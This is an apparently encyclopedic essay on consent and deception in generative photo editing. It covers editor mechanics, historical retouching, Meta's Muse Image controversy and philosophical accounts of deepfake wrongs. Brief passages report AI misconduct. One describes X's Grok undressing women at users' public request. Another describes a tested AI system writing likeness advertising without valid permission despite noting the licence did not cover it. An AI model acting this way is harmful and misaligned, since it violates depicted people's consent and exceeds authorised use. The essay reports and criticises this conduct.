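# Consent and content integrity in generative photo editing

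## How generative editing changes a photograph, and whom it affects

Generative photo editing uses a machine-learning model to alter an existing photograph by producing new picture content to fit a request. The user types an instruction, such as "remove the man on the left" or "put us on a beach", and a few seconds later the tool returns a picture in which the change looks photographic. Cropping and brightening only rework what the camera recorded, but to remove the man, the model has to generate the part of the wall that he hid from the camera.

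Generative photo editing tools are now ordinary consumer software. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT's image tool and the related models available to developers, counting both edits and pictures made from scratch. Any edit that shows a real person raises the questions of whether that person agreed to it and whether it misleads the people who see it. The way the software works is relevant to both.

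### How an editor produces a picture

The best-documented editors are those whose makers publish their designs, including FLUX.1 Kontext from the German company Black Forest Labs and Qwen-Image-Edit from Alibaba. They work in much the same way.

The photograph first goes through an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses a picture into lists of numbers while the other rebuilds the picture from them. Each list is called a *token* and represents a small patch of the image. Compression loses a little information, so the rebuilt photograph differs slightly from the original even when nobody has asked for a change. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) compressed and rebuilt 4,096 images with their autoencoder. The results matched the originals at 31.1 decibels of PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel measure of agreement on which higher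 is closer), which corresponds to a typical error of nearly 3% of the full brightness range.

A text encoder also turns the written request into tokens. The tool then creates a third block of tokens for the output, filled with random noise. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these output tokens change step by step from noise into a picture while the request and the source photograph stay fixed. At each step, the network uses the request, the source, the current state of the output and the time elapsed to compute a "velocity", the direction in which the output tokens should move next.

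The network learns these velocities from examples of finished edits. Training blends the finished picture x with pure noise ε in some proportion t, giving z = (1 − t)x + tε, so t = 1 is all noise and t = 0 is the clean picture. The network receives z, t, the original photograph and the instruction, and training penalises the squared distance between its output and ε − x, the direction of the straight line from picture to noise. In use, the tool starts at t = 1 and steps back along the predicted direction. Ordinary sampling takes 50 to 250 passes through the network. Batifol and colleagues trained their tool to use fewer passes, and it returns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three to five seconds.

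A mechanism called attention ties the output to the person in the original photograph. Each token's new value is a weighted mix of information from all the other tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. An output patch that is turning into an eye can put heavy weight on the source patches that show the eye. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) identifies this repeated retrieval of source details as the process that a defence against editing has to disrupt. The face in the result is therefore newly generated under strong guidance from the original, and no part of it is copied directly.

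OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator that can transform input pictures. OpenAI described it as autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image in sequence, with each piece depending on the pieces before it, rather than by removing noise.

### Changes nobody asked for

Many editing tools confine new content to a marked area, or *mask*, that the user paints or software outlines. *SAM-Flow* (2026) reviews these methods, which regenerate the masked area and keep the rest of the source photograph. The simplest version combines the two images at the end as W × edited + (1 − W) × original, where W is 1 inside the mask, 0 outside it (leaving those pixels exactly as they were), and between 0 and 1 along a softened edge.

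Editing by instruction alone doesn't limit which parts of a photograph can change. He et al. attribute this to attention, which links every output token to every other and protects none of them from change, so the model has to regenerate the whole picture, including everything the user never mentioned. They call the result over-editing. In one of their examples, a request to add something also beautified the person in the portrait, and in another, a request to remove something also shifted an elephant.

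*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an editor alters the parts of a picture it should leave alone. The researchers ran Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 test edits for which people had drawn the area that ought to change, and compared everything outside that area with the original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images match more closely, was only 12.1 decibels, a typical error of about a quarter of the brightness range. It fell to 9.9 when they fed outputs back in for further rounds. Those figures probably overstate what a viewer would notice. The test shrank the pictures to 512 pixels a side, and a subset scored 22.3 at the editor's preferred 1,024. PSNR also drops as much for a slight zoom of the whole frame as for a repainted wall. But when the researchers used the hand-drawn masks to paste only the edited areas into the originals,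 the surroundings stayed exactly the same, so the drift comes from regenerating the whole picture and is avoidable.

However, a mask works well only if its outline is accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that on 48% of turns, pasting through a software-drawn mask still altered a face or piece of text that should have stayed the same. Adding a separate check on those faces and texts reduced this to 2%.

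Generative editors can change a person's appearance in ways the user didn't request. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, had three open editors each apply 20 requests to 84 portraits, for a total of 5,040 edits. The requests included showing the sitter as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none asked for a different skin tone, race or gender. AI judges scored the skin as lighter in 62–71% of the results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Black and Indian sitters and 44% for White sitters. The evidence that the editors lighten skin is stronger than the evidence for how much they lighten it. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, human raters who looked at 500 of the pictures gave averages of about 3.2, compared with roughly 3.5 to 3.6 from the AI judges, but they also saw differences between racial groups. A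 user who asked only for a new uniform can end up sharing a picture in which the sitter's skin tone has changed, quite possibly without noticing.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes edits that change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of the original's details. The release also lets users place comments on the picture to focus an edit.

### Closed-frame and open-frame edits

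Batifol and colleagues demonstrate successive edits to a photograph of a woman with something covering part of her face. The first instruction is "remove the thing from her face", and the tool returns the same scene with her face uncovered. This is a *closed-frame edit*, a change to something within the original scene. The next instruction is to show her taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, and the tool generates that image. This is an *open-frame edit*, which takes a person or object out of a photograph and puts them in a newly generated scene.

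The terms "closed-frame" and "open-frame" come from Grebe and colleagues, who treat them as the ends of a spectrum. A swapped background falls somewhere in the middle, but they count it as closed-frame, although the result may show a person somewhere they have never been. They also tested current open editors on both kinds of edit. Human raters judged about 89% of edits successful in both groups of 150 with FLUX.2, a larger successor to the Kontext model. A smaller editor, FIBO-Edit, succeeded on 86% of the closed-frame edits and 59% of the open-frame ones. All the people in the test pictures were synthetic, so the rates for real snapshots may differ.

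People altered pictures by hand long before generative editing. In the 1860s the printer William Pate put Abraham Lincoln's head on the body of the pro-slavery politician John C. Calhoun, using an 1852 engraving of Calhoun and an 1864 photograph of Lincoln, according to Mississippi State University Libraries. The composite was a hand-drawn engraving, but people in the 1980s mistook it for a photograph, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. Soviet retouchers under Stalin worked on real photographs. A Hoover Institution review describes how they replaced the disgraced politician Lev Kamenev with a bush and the secret police chief Nikolai Yezhov with a stretch of canal, and how they had to re-create another man's suit when they cut one official out of a group portrait. A picture in the Tate archive shows Stalin among ten men in 1925, but the version printed in 1939 has four. The collector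 David King, quoted in The Photographers' Gallery's *David King* (2005), described long hours of retouching and work with airbrush and scalpel.

Edits that once took hours with a scalpel now take seconds and a typed sentence. A less obvious change is that reproducing a person's likeness takes fewer source pictures. A hand-made composite needed a picture of every part it showed. DJangi (2024), in *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes*, describes a heroic portrait of General Grant on horseback that someone assembled from three photographs, one for the head, one for the horse and body and one for the background. Earlier generative tools could place a given person in new scenes, but many needed extra training on pictures of that person first. Current editors need neither a picture of every part nor this extra training. Grebe and colleagues stress that one photo, which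 almost everyone has online, is enough to put a real person in a scene that no camera recorded.

### The parties and the two questions

A generative edit involves four parties. The *depicted person* is any real, identifiable person shown in the original photograph or the edited one. This includes a bystander at the edge of the frame, a colleague the edit removes, and a stranger it adds to a gathering they never attended. The *user* asks for the edit. The *viewer* sees the result, often without seeing the request that produced it. The *toolmaker* is the company or group that builds or runs the editor.

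One person can have more than one of these roles. Someone who smooths their own skin in a selfie is both the user and the depicted person, and no one else needs to agree to the edit. Users also view their own edits and are usually the best-informed viewers, though the skin-tone results suggest that they can miss things too.

A company that hosts an editing service can refuse requests because the editor runs on its computers. OpenAI wrote that the added realism of its ChatGPT Images 2.0 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes (fabricated pictures of real people or events), including political and sexual ones. An open-weight editor, whose trained parameters anyone can download, runs on the user's own machine, where nobody checks requests. For that reason, Grebe and colleagues try to protect the photograph itself by making small changes before it is shared that are meant to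 spoil later edits.

Consent and deception are separate issues that involve different people. The people who edit a photograph may have the depicted person's consent, yet whoever presents the picture may still deceive viewers. An edit made without consent can also be presented honestly.

| | Viewers not misled | Viewers misled |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent given** | A journalist's colleague becomes a medieval knight | Retouchers erase Stalin's scars from his portraits |
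| **Consent not given** | Users ask a chatbot, in public, to undress women in their own photographs | Retouchers erase Yezhov from a photograph with Stalin |

gen-ai.news' *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT’s New Image Model* (2026) reported that the photography site PetaPixel used Drake, a staff member, to test ChatGPT's updated image model. He very probably agreed, given his job and his name in the headline, and no reader will take the armour as real. Plenty of everyday editing is similar. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) mentions soccer cards that its writer made for a son's team. If the cards show the players, they belong in the same category only if the other families agreed, and a busy parent may not ask them.

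DJangi recounts how the art departments of Soviet publications airbrushed out Stalin's smallpox scars. Stalin probably did not mind, but the edits still misled readers about his appearance, so an edit can mislead viewers without wronging the person pictured. The degree varies, and a viewer who assumes that every official portrait is retouched is misled only slightly by one more.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok, in public replies, to undress women who had posted photographs of themselves. Anyone reading such a thread could see the request above the picture and knew that the woman had not posed that way. That knowledge did not help her, and a label saying "edited with AI" would have added nothing to it.

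Removing Yezhov, the police chief, from a photograph with Stalin was a failure of both consent and content integrity. He never agreed to it, and the later print showed Stalin walking beside open water where Yezhov had been.

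## What a depicted person's consent covers

Consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Someone who walks into a stranger's house is trespassing unless the owner has invited them in. Dougherty, in *Consent*, describes this permission as releasing other people from a duty. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, adds that the release is limited, because the owner keeps her rights and makes an exception only for certain people and acts. Inviting one visitor in does not admit anyone else or allow the visitor to kiss her. For a photograph, the *scope of consent* is the uses, audiences and changes that the depicted person has agreed to.

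An act requires consent only if it would wrong someone without it. Theories differ on why altering someone's picture would wrong them, and some edits are too trivial to wrong anyone. Manson mentions the courtesy of asking before sitting beside a stranger on a park bench, although the stranger probably has no right to keep the seat empty. Asking a friend before brightening a group photo is also a courtesy, but asking before changing her face is more than a courtesy because that edit could wrong her.

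### The conditions of valid consent

Philosophers have worked out the conditions for valid consent in most detail for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three: the person must be competent to decide, have adequate information and agree voluntarily. These requirements become stricter as the intervention becomes riskier or more private, and the same approach suits photographs. A nod is enough to add a funny hat to someone's picture in a family chat, but using their face in an advertisement requires asking them explicitly and getting an explicit answer.

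Competence to consent depends on the decision. In one of Manson's examples, a person with dementia can decide whether a neighbour may come in, but not whether to have major surgery. Similarly, a ten-year-old can agree to have cartoon ears added to her photo, but she cannot judge how a widely shared picture might affect her at twenty.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats understanding as a separate requirement, so a competent person who agrees freely must also understand what she is authorising. She does not need to know every detail. Manson imagines a patient who agrees to a blood test without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. Her consent is still valid because using Scottish equipment, unlike puncturing her skin, does not need her permission. Similarly, a person depicted in a photo does not usually need to know the brand of the editing tool, but she does need to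 know if it will reshape her face or if the result will appear in an advertisement.

People differ over which details matter to them. One legal standard in medicine requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while another requires them to disclose what the particular patient would want to know. If an edit removes a headscarf that a woman wears for religious reasons, someone who knows her should mention the removal when asking for her consent, even if most people would not care about a missing scarf.

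Consent is not voluntary if it is given under threat, even an unspoken one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose doctor asks him to join a study, and who fears that his care will suffer if he refuses. If the fear is well founded, the usual view is that his agreement does not count. An employee whose manager asks to "modernise" her staff portrait may be in a similar position.

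Consent can be broad and still have limits. In Manson's example, someone who asks for five red apples leaves open which apples, but has not asked for green ones. Similarly, "Do what you like with my picture for the reunion slideshow" allows many edits the speaker has never imagined, but it doesn't allow putting the picture on a billboard. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that generative systems can produce countless representations of a person that she could not foresee, so her consent can be neither informed nor specific. This is a serious objection to handing over one's likeness for unlimited future use, but a much weaker one to a single edit, where the user can name the change and the audience before asking.

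The last condition is the power to withdraw consent. A friend who said yes at a party is closer to a patient, who can usually stop a treatment she agreed to. A professional model with a signed contract is closer to someone who has sold a car and cannot take it back. Withdrawal can stop further edits and oblige the user to take down a post, but it cannot remove copies that other people have saved.

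*Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) reports tests of AI systems that had to check permissions to use people's likenesses. Across 540 runs, the systems never approved a use when the permission was refused, withdrawn, unverified or too narrow. Tracking changing consent is therefore technically feasible if someone has recorded it. Acting on it is harder, as one system still wrote advertising material for the likeness in most runs without valid permission, often while noting that the licence did not cover the use.

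### Four separate agreements

A man who grins at a colleague's phone at an office party has agreed to be photographed. He has said nothing, but by convention posing signals consent, as holding out an arm does for a blood test. He has not agreed to appear on the company's public page. If he later says "fine, post it", he has agreed to the posting of that picture as it is, and a colleague who wants to add a moustache has to ask again. He may well agree to the moustache but still not want anyone else to see it.

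A person can give almost any combination of these four agreements: to be photographed, to have the photo posted, to have it edited and to have the edit shared. Someone may refuse to let friends post the original but happily share a version that hides her face. Someone trying out hairstyles, a use Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), has agreed to the edit, but perhaps nobody else should see it.

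In real conversations, consent is often vague. "Sure, touch it up" could refer to the lighting or the speaker's nose. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people editing photographs of their own memories, gives some idea of what such a phrase normally covers. Participants broadly accepted changes to the background and rated edits to faces worst. One said that an altered face was like "looking at another person". Six were more willing to accept changes to clothing or posture. Because participants were judging pictures from their own lives, the study is only indirect evidence about what they would let others do, but it suggests that vague consent is more likely to cover changes to the background than changes to the face.

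Philosophers disagree about whether unstated limits on consent count. Suppose a woman gives a friend her photo and says "touch it up", but privately means "anything except my nose". Some philosophers hold that consent is a mental act, so the friend wrongs her if he slims her nose, though he may not be to blame. Others hold that consent must be expressed. On their view he does not wrong her, because she could easily have mentioned the limit. He can avoid the problem by asking first. On either view, "touch it up" does not permit a sexualised edit, because ordinary shared understanding already excludes that. Time limits are often just as obvious. Manson points out that a yes to "may I kiss you?" has expired if the suitor comes back twenty years later.

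### Does posting a photo publicly permit anyone to edit it?

Many people think that whoever puts a picture on the open internet has accepted whatever happens to it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone who posts a photograph publicly agrees that anyone may see it.
2. Anyone who may see a photograph may also alter it.
3. A poster who disliked this could have made the account private or switched off reuse, so doing neither counts as agreement.
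4. The poster's agreement covers everyone in the photograph.
5. Therefore, anyone may edit a publicly posted photograph, whoever is in it.

The claim about seeing is mostly right. Strangers can view a public account, so its owner has little reason to complain when one does.

Consent to a photo being seen does not extend to altering it, just as a patient who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her leg. Those who think it does can reply, as Techopedia notes, that strangers could already download public photos and put them into an editor. That is true, but being able to edit a photo does not show that the person in it consented.

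The licence that Instagram users grant to Meta, the platform's owner, is a better defence, but it does not cover a stranger who saves a picture and edits it elsewhere. HuffPost UK quotes the licence, which lets Meta modify users' content, create derivative works from it and pass those rights on. These are rights in the content, and *Consent as Continuing Governance* stresses that owning the copyright in a picture does not give anyone the right to use the likeness of the person it shows. Several of the AI systems in its tests blurred this distinction. When there was no licence, they took the label "AI-generated" as a sign that no real person was involved, and a statement that the requester owned the file strengthened this reading.

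Clicking "accept" on terms of service probably isn't informed consent to later edits either. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that clearer policies cannot fix this kind of notice, because it depends on people understanding everything relevant to their choice when they sign up. Someone who joined Instagram in 2015 could not have read about edits that place her in new scenes from a typed request.

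Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy is a better test. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Some of these norms cover what is appropriate to reveal there, and others cover where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may discuss a patient's symptoms with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but should leave out the patient's name. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* divide a flow of information into five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

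Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself finishing a marathon so that relatives and other runners can congratulate her. When a stranger puts the picture into an editor, the subject and the photograph are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. The fact that she posted it publicly does not settle what she consented to. The slides cite work by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum that found people have privacy expectations even about public records and about location data from public places.

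Nissenbaum's theory does not support a general ban on editing public pictures. On a forum where people post snapshots and ask strangers to improve them, editing is what the forum is for. The theory also covers only part of what an editor does. It explains why the stranger needed permission to put the marathon picture into the tool, since doing so passes on information about the runner. But if the tool then shows her collapsing at the finish, that information is invented, and norms about passing on true facts do not obviously cover it, so the objection to the invented scene needs another basis.

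The remaining claims are that silence counts as agreement and that the person who posts a photo can consent for everyone in it. Meta put both into practice in July 2026.

### Muse Image and consent by default

Meta launched Muse Image, an image model built into its Meta AI assistant, on 7 July 2026. One feature, an open-frame edit, let a user type the name of any adult's public Instagram account and place the person shown in its photos in a new picture. Mediaweek's *Meta rolls out Muse Image across Meta AI* reported that Meta intended the feature for uses such as event invitations and personalised graphics. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders were included unless they opted out, and that they were not notified when someone used their likeness.

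To opt out, users had to open Instagram's settings, find "Sharing and Reuse" and turn off separate switches for posts and reels. MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* (2026) warned that the switches were still rolling out and that some users might not see them for a day or two. Turning them off did not affect images people had already made. The feature excluded private accounts and those of under-18s.

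The feature quickly drew objections. The consumer group Public Citizen called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers, demanded clear and documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged her followers to opt out too. AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026) quoted Allegra Spender, an independent MP in Australia, as saying she was "really worried". *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* (Ticong, 2026) cites Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said that people who posted photos years ago could not have expected this use.

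Meta defended the feature by citing the opt-out and built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. On 10 July, Meta announced that the feature, which had lasted a little over three days, had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

Defenders of an opt-out system often appeal to *presumed consent*. Under some countries' opt-out rules for organ donation, doctors can take organs from a dead person unless the person objected while alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of the term. It may mean that people have actually agreed by staying silent, which is plausible only where a convention gives silence that meaning, as when a patient lets a nurse approach with a syringe. Or it may mean that they would have agreed if asked.

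Muse Image does badly on both. The feature was hours old, so no convention existed, and account holders who had not heard of it, or whose switches had not yet appeared, expressed nothing by leaving their settings alone. Whether most of them would have agreed is harder to establish, because the loudest critics were unions, agencies and campaigners, and Meta's retreat does not show what most Instagram users thought. But the lack of notice left Meta with little basis for presuming agreement. It also made withdrawal difficult, since people cannot object to a picture they have never seen. Organ donation has a further justification, because the recipient gains enormously and the dead lose little, while a party invitation offers no comparable benefit.

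Going private could also be costly for creators and small businesses, who, as Ticong points out, often depend on a public profile for their income. Their staying public is weak evidence that they welcomed edits by strangers.

The withdrawal was partial. *Meta's Muse image and your Instagram photos* (2026), a guide from Pixsy, which sells image monitoring, noted in October that Muse Image was still available and that Meta had not said it had removed the pictures people had already made. Users can still upload photos to the tool, presumably including ones saved from someone else's account.

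Muse Image also shows why the poster cannot consent for everyone in a photograph. Meta excluded children's own accounts, but Ticong found no explanation of how the tool handled a child who appeared in an adult's public post. An opt-out switch applies to an account, and the people in that account's photographs may not have accounts themselves. As Manson notes, a person can normally release others only from duties owed to herself, so the poster's permission can cover only her own face.

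### A wedding photo of four people

A hypothetical photograph shows Maya, the bride, with her brother Tom and two guests, Lena and Karl. A cousin took it and sent it to all four. Lena and Karl have since separated, and Lena wants to use a generative editor to remove him from the photograph.

The cousin may have copyright in the photograph, but that is separate from the consent of the people in it. Lena can agree to changes to herself. Even if Maya and Tom also agree, the three of them cannot outvote Karl, because none of them can give up his claim for him.

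The strength of Karl's claim depends on what Lena does with the picture. If she keeps the edited version on her phone, he has little to complain about. She could have cropped him out if he had been standing at the edge, and he has no right to a place in her private album. Telling him would be a courtesy at most, and perhaps an unkind one. If she posts it as "the four of us, minus one", he might reasonably dislike the joke. If she asks Maya to put it in the official wedding album, it becomes part of the family's record of who was there, so she should ask Karl. He could consistently agree to be removed from Lena's profile picture but not from the album.

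Maya and Tom have a stake too, even though Lena does not mean to change them. As He and colleagues found, editing by instruction regenerates the whole picture, so a request to remove Karl may also smooth Maya's skin or change Tom's smile. Their agreement to "take Karl out" does not cover those changes. Lena can respect it by masking the area around Karl, comparing the faces with the original and showing Maya and Tom the result before she posts it. If Tom changes his mind a month later, she can delete her post, but she should tell him that other guests may have saved it.

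### Children and the dead

Parents can consent for their children, but Manson notes that this power covers only their own, so a father who posts an edited class photo can consent only for his own child. The power is also temporary, because children take over their own decisions as they mature. Manson asks whether this should happen all at once or through a period of shared control. For edits, shared control seems right well before adulthood. A parent may still refuse a public post that a twelve-year-old has agreed to, but should normally accept her refusal. Since parents hold this power to protect the child, they cannot consent to a sexualised edit.

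Dead people cannot give or withdraw consent. Their earlier wishes are the best guide if anyone knows them. Otherwise, relatives can try to judge what the person would have said, rather than what they themselves would like. Meta advertises one-tap restoration of old family photos, and few people would have objected to having scratches removed from their portraits. A grandfather might not have accepted an edit that shows him embracing a grandchild he never met, and some families would treasure such a picture while others would find it unbearable. Using his image to advertise insurance would require evidence that he would have approved, however sure his heirs are. Philosophers dispute whether the dead can be wronged, but living relatives have feelings about such pictures, and one relative's approval does not settle the matter for the others.

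### Public figures

Politicians and film stars who choose public life accept that people will photograph and criticise them, but they do not consent to edits of their image. A cartoonist who draws a minister as a pig does not need the minister's agreement, because free criticism of the powerful would be worth little if they could veto it. The same reasoning covers an obviously satirical edit of the minister at work, but it does not support a sexualised edit of him or one that invents a family scene.

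Performers raise a different problem because they earn a living from their likeness. Creative Artists Agency wanted its clients to be able to restrict and monitor the use of their likenesses and prevent false endorsements. An actor who has posed for thousands of publicity photographs has agreed to let people see her face in connection with her films, but that consent doesn't cover a skincare company editing its bottle into her hand.

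### Bystanders and people who disappear

Bystanders seldom know that they are in a picture, and the user usually has no way to find them. Requiring their consent for every edit would make it almost impossible to alter a photograph of a busy street. US rules for medical research are a useful precedent because they let review boards waive informed consent for some studies that involve no more than minimal risk. Erasing an unknown tourist from a beach photo, which Meta advertises as removing a "photobomber", is similarly low-risk and may even protect the tourist's privacy. Making the same tourist look drunk is not low-risk, and the difficulty of finding her to ask is then a reason not to make the edit.

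Erasing someone from a photo, unlike altering them, leaves no false likeness, so ordinary likeness rules can miss it. *Consent as Continuing Governance* recommends that likeness policies apply to any depiction of an identifiable person, including edited ones, but a picture no longer depicts someone who has been erased from it. To catch the erasure, a reviewer would have to compare the edited picture with the original.

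Whether an erased person's consent matters depends on what their presence in the photograph showed. A tourist erased from a beach photograph loses nothing, but a researcher whose colleagues erase her from the team photograph before announcing a discovery loses a public sign that she belonged to the team. Her agreement to be in the original photograph does not cover the removal, and her colleagues still need to ask her even though her face does not appear in the edited version.

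## Why altering someone's picture without consent may wrong them

An edit needs consent only if making it without consent would wrong the person in the picture. Most philosophers who have tried to explain this wrong focused on deepfake pornography, in which someone uses machine learning to put a real person into sexual material. They disagree about why deepfake pornography is wrong, and their explanations lead to different conclusions about milder edits, such as slimming a friend or removing a former partner.

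### Harm to the person shown

The simplest explanation is that some edits harm the people they show, and harming someone without good reason is wrong. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) collects examples of such harm from earlier writers, including blackmail, extortion, false endorsements, damage to reputation and career, and serious emotional distress.

An altered picture can harm the person in it even if nobody believes it. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe "illocutionary harm", which a person suffers when someone illegitimately forces her to say something she would rather not say. They retell a well-known and probably false story in which Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an election opponent had sex with pigs. In the story, Johnson knew that nobody would believe the rumour but wanted to make the man deny it. A faked video would put far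 more pressure on the opponent to respond, and having to hold a press conference to deny it would harm him even if every viewer believed him.

A fake can wrong the person it depicts even when its message is true. In 2001 a tabloid printed real photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi had not publicly come out, and she could avoid the subject for several years because respectable publications did not raise it. Rini and Cohen point out that a fake video of her announcing that she was a lesbian would have forced her to confirm or deny it.

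They also warn, more speculatively, of "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone shows a person many slightly altered recordings of her own life until she stops trusting her memory. Each edit might change only a detail of last week's dinner, so a very harmful campaign could consist entirely of edits that look trivial on their own.

Harm explains why a doctored picture that gets a teacher fired is worse than one that embarrasses her for an afternoon, and why a clearly labelled fake in a lesson about fakes may be fine. But it doesn't easily explain how an edit with no bad effects could wrong someone. Kirkpatrick compares such edits to trespassing in someone's house without damaging anything, or secretly photographing someone after promising not to. Both acts seem to wrong somebody, although nobody is worse off. Philosophers call this a *bare wronging*. If an unauthorised edit can be a bare wronging,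 harm only partly explains why altering someone's picture may wrong them.

### Control over how one is presented

Damage to reputation is not the whole problem with deepfake pornography, according to de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. She argues that such a video would wrong a woman even if she were the only person who ever saw it. Her own explanation runs roughly as follows:

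1. A person's face and voice are central to who they are, both to themselves and to other people.
2. People form their social identity through dealings with others, and they can normally influence how they come across.
3. A realistic fake portrays a person in a way that she had no chance to influence.
4. People therefore have a moral right to protection against realistic portrayals of themselves that they would object to.

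De Ruiter would judge each fake by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended, rather than ban all fakes. In one of her examples, a husband makes a video of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show. The wife knows she was never on the show, and if she enjoys the joke, he has not wronged her. Similarly, a synthetic voice can let someone who can no longer speak present themselves as they wish.

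The maker's intention matters partly because a fake can wrong people other than the person it depicts. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who consents to his team ordering an obviously fake recording of him insulting a minority, to stir up ethnic tension. The recording wrongs the minority, even though the politician has no complaint about it.

De Ruiter's account covers many ordinary edits that are borderline cases under accounts based on harm. If someone straightens a colleague's nose in a portrait and posts it, the colleague can object even if everyone admires the result. However, an objection alone does not establish a wrong. People also object to accurate photographs of themselves yawning, and ministers object to satire, so the account needs a criterion for which objections count.

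It also explains less about pictures that stay private. Kirkpatrick makes this point against de Ruiter and two other philosophers, Story and Jenkins, who argue that spreading fakes tampers with a person's social identity. A picture that nobody else sees doesn't change how other people regard the person in it. Story and Jenkins accept this consequence and doubt that making a pornographic deepfake and keeping it entirely to oneself is inherently wrong.

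### Sexual autonomy and the degrading of women

A *sexualised edit* undresses a real person or places them in a sexual pose or scene. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that making one without the person's consent wrongs them, whatever happens to the picture afterwards. She begins with real recordings. If the owner of a rented flat uses a hidden camera to film two people having consensual sex there, he wrongs them even though they consented to the sex. A sexual image therefore needs consent separate from consent to the act. If so, a fake needs consent too, even though no act took place.

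Benn gives two reasons why a fake can count as an image "of" someone. It may look like her, or its maker may have started from a photograph of her. The link to the photograph gives her a claim even if the final picture is too blurred to recognise her. But the link can become too weak to matter, as when someone uses a single pixel of her skin colour in a picture of somebody else.

Benn also explains why two more familiar objections do not cover every case. Defamation makes a person look depraved or ridiculous, but a fake image of child abuse wrongs the child without doing either. An invasion of privacy intrudes on someone's real private life, but a fake made from a public holiday snapshot only simulates an intrusion.

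Her argument has the advantage of not depending on disputed evidence about the effects of pornography, but it does depend on treating a fake like a hidden recording. A sceptic can reply that, unlike a fake, a hidden recording captures something the couple actually did, so the need for consent may not carry over.

Other writers focus on what sexualised fakes do to women. Rini and Cohen call them "virtual domination". They describe Reddit users who requested particular actresses in particular sex acts as casually as people order pizza toppings. They say this turns a specific woman into a digital toy and ignores that she has a will of her own. Early face-swap videos also used the bodies of pornographic performers without their consent. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, likewise argues that the main harm comes from making and circulating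 the pictures without consent rather than from deceiving viewers.

Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those used women's faces. Those figures predate editors that work from a typed request, but this targeting of women helps explain why a sexualised edit of a woman is more than a crude joke about one person. It does not explain the whole wrong, however. Kirkpatrick asks readers to imagine a rich, white, heterosexual man as the victim. Such an edit would hardly help to oppress men, but it still seems to wrong him.

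### Ownership of one's likeness

Kirkpatrick cites Sturino, who defends the view that a person's likeness is their private property and that using it without asking is therefore a kind of taking. This view suits commercial cases well, such as one from 1977, in which the US Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball performer against a broadcaster that had used his act without permission.

Outside commerce, treating a person's likeness as her property gives her too much power over it. An owner can normally forbid any use of her property, but a person cannot reasonably forbid a stranger to show her photograph to a hairdresser and ask for the same cut. Owners can also sell their property outright, but it is hard to believe that a woman could permanently sell the power to decide who may edit pictures of her to make her appear undressed.

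Kirkpatrick considers his account compatible with Sturino's, but he bases it on authority. He argues that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and that this interest matters even when no other interest is affected. He compares an unauthorised fake to a forged cheque. Suppose Ann owes Bob £50, and Bob steals her chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. He receives only what she owes him, but he has still wronged her, because only Ann may sign her cheques.

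In his parallel case, someone re-creates a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and the actor's face. The fake reveals nothing new and doesn't misrepresent the actor's career, so objections based on privacy or reputation have little force. But the actor agreed only to the original performance.

Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation to avoid forbidding caricatures. A painter who works from a celebrity's photograph interprets her through his own skill, while deepfake software processes her features as raw material and generates a performance that appears to be hers. Kirkpatrick calls this use of her features "algorithmic conscription" and claims that people have a specific right against it.

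Kirkpatrick's distinction between software and paint fits photo editors poorly. A tool that turns a friend into a cartoon also processes her face. Editing by instruction regenerates the whole picture, so a request to remove a litter bin behind a crowd processes every face in it. Few people would say that this wrongs the crowd. But a painter could produce a photorealistic nude of his neighbour, and using a brush does not seem to make that acceptable. What the picture shows the person doing probably matters more than how it was made. If so, Kirkpatrick's idea that people should author the actions attributed to them still holds, but his distinction does not.

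### The pervert's dilemma

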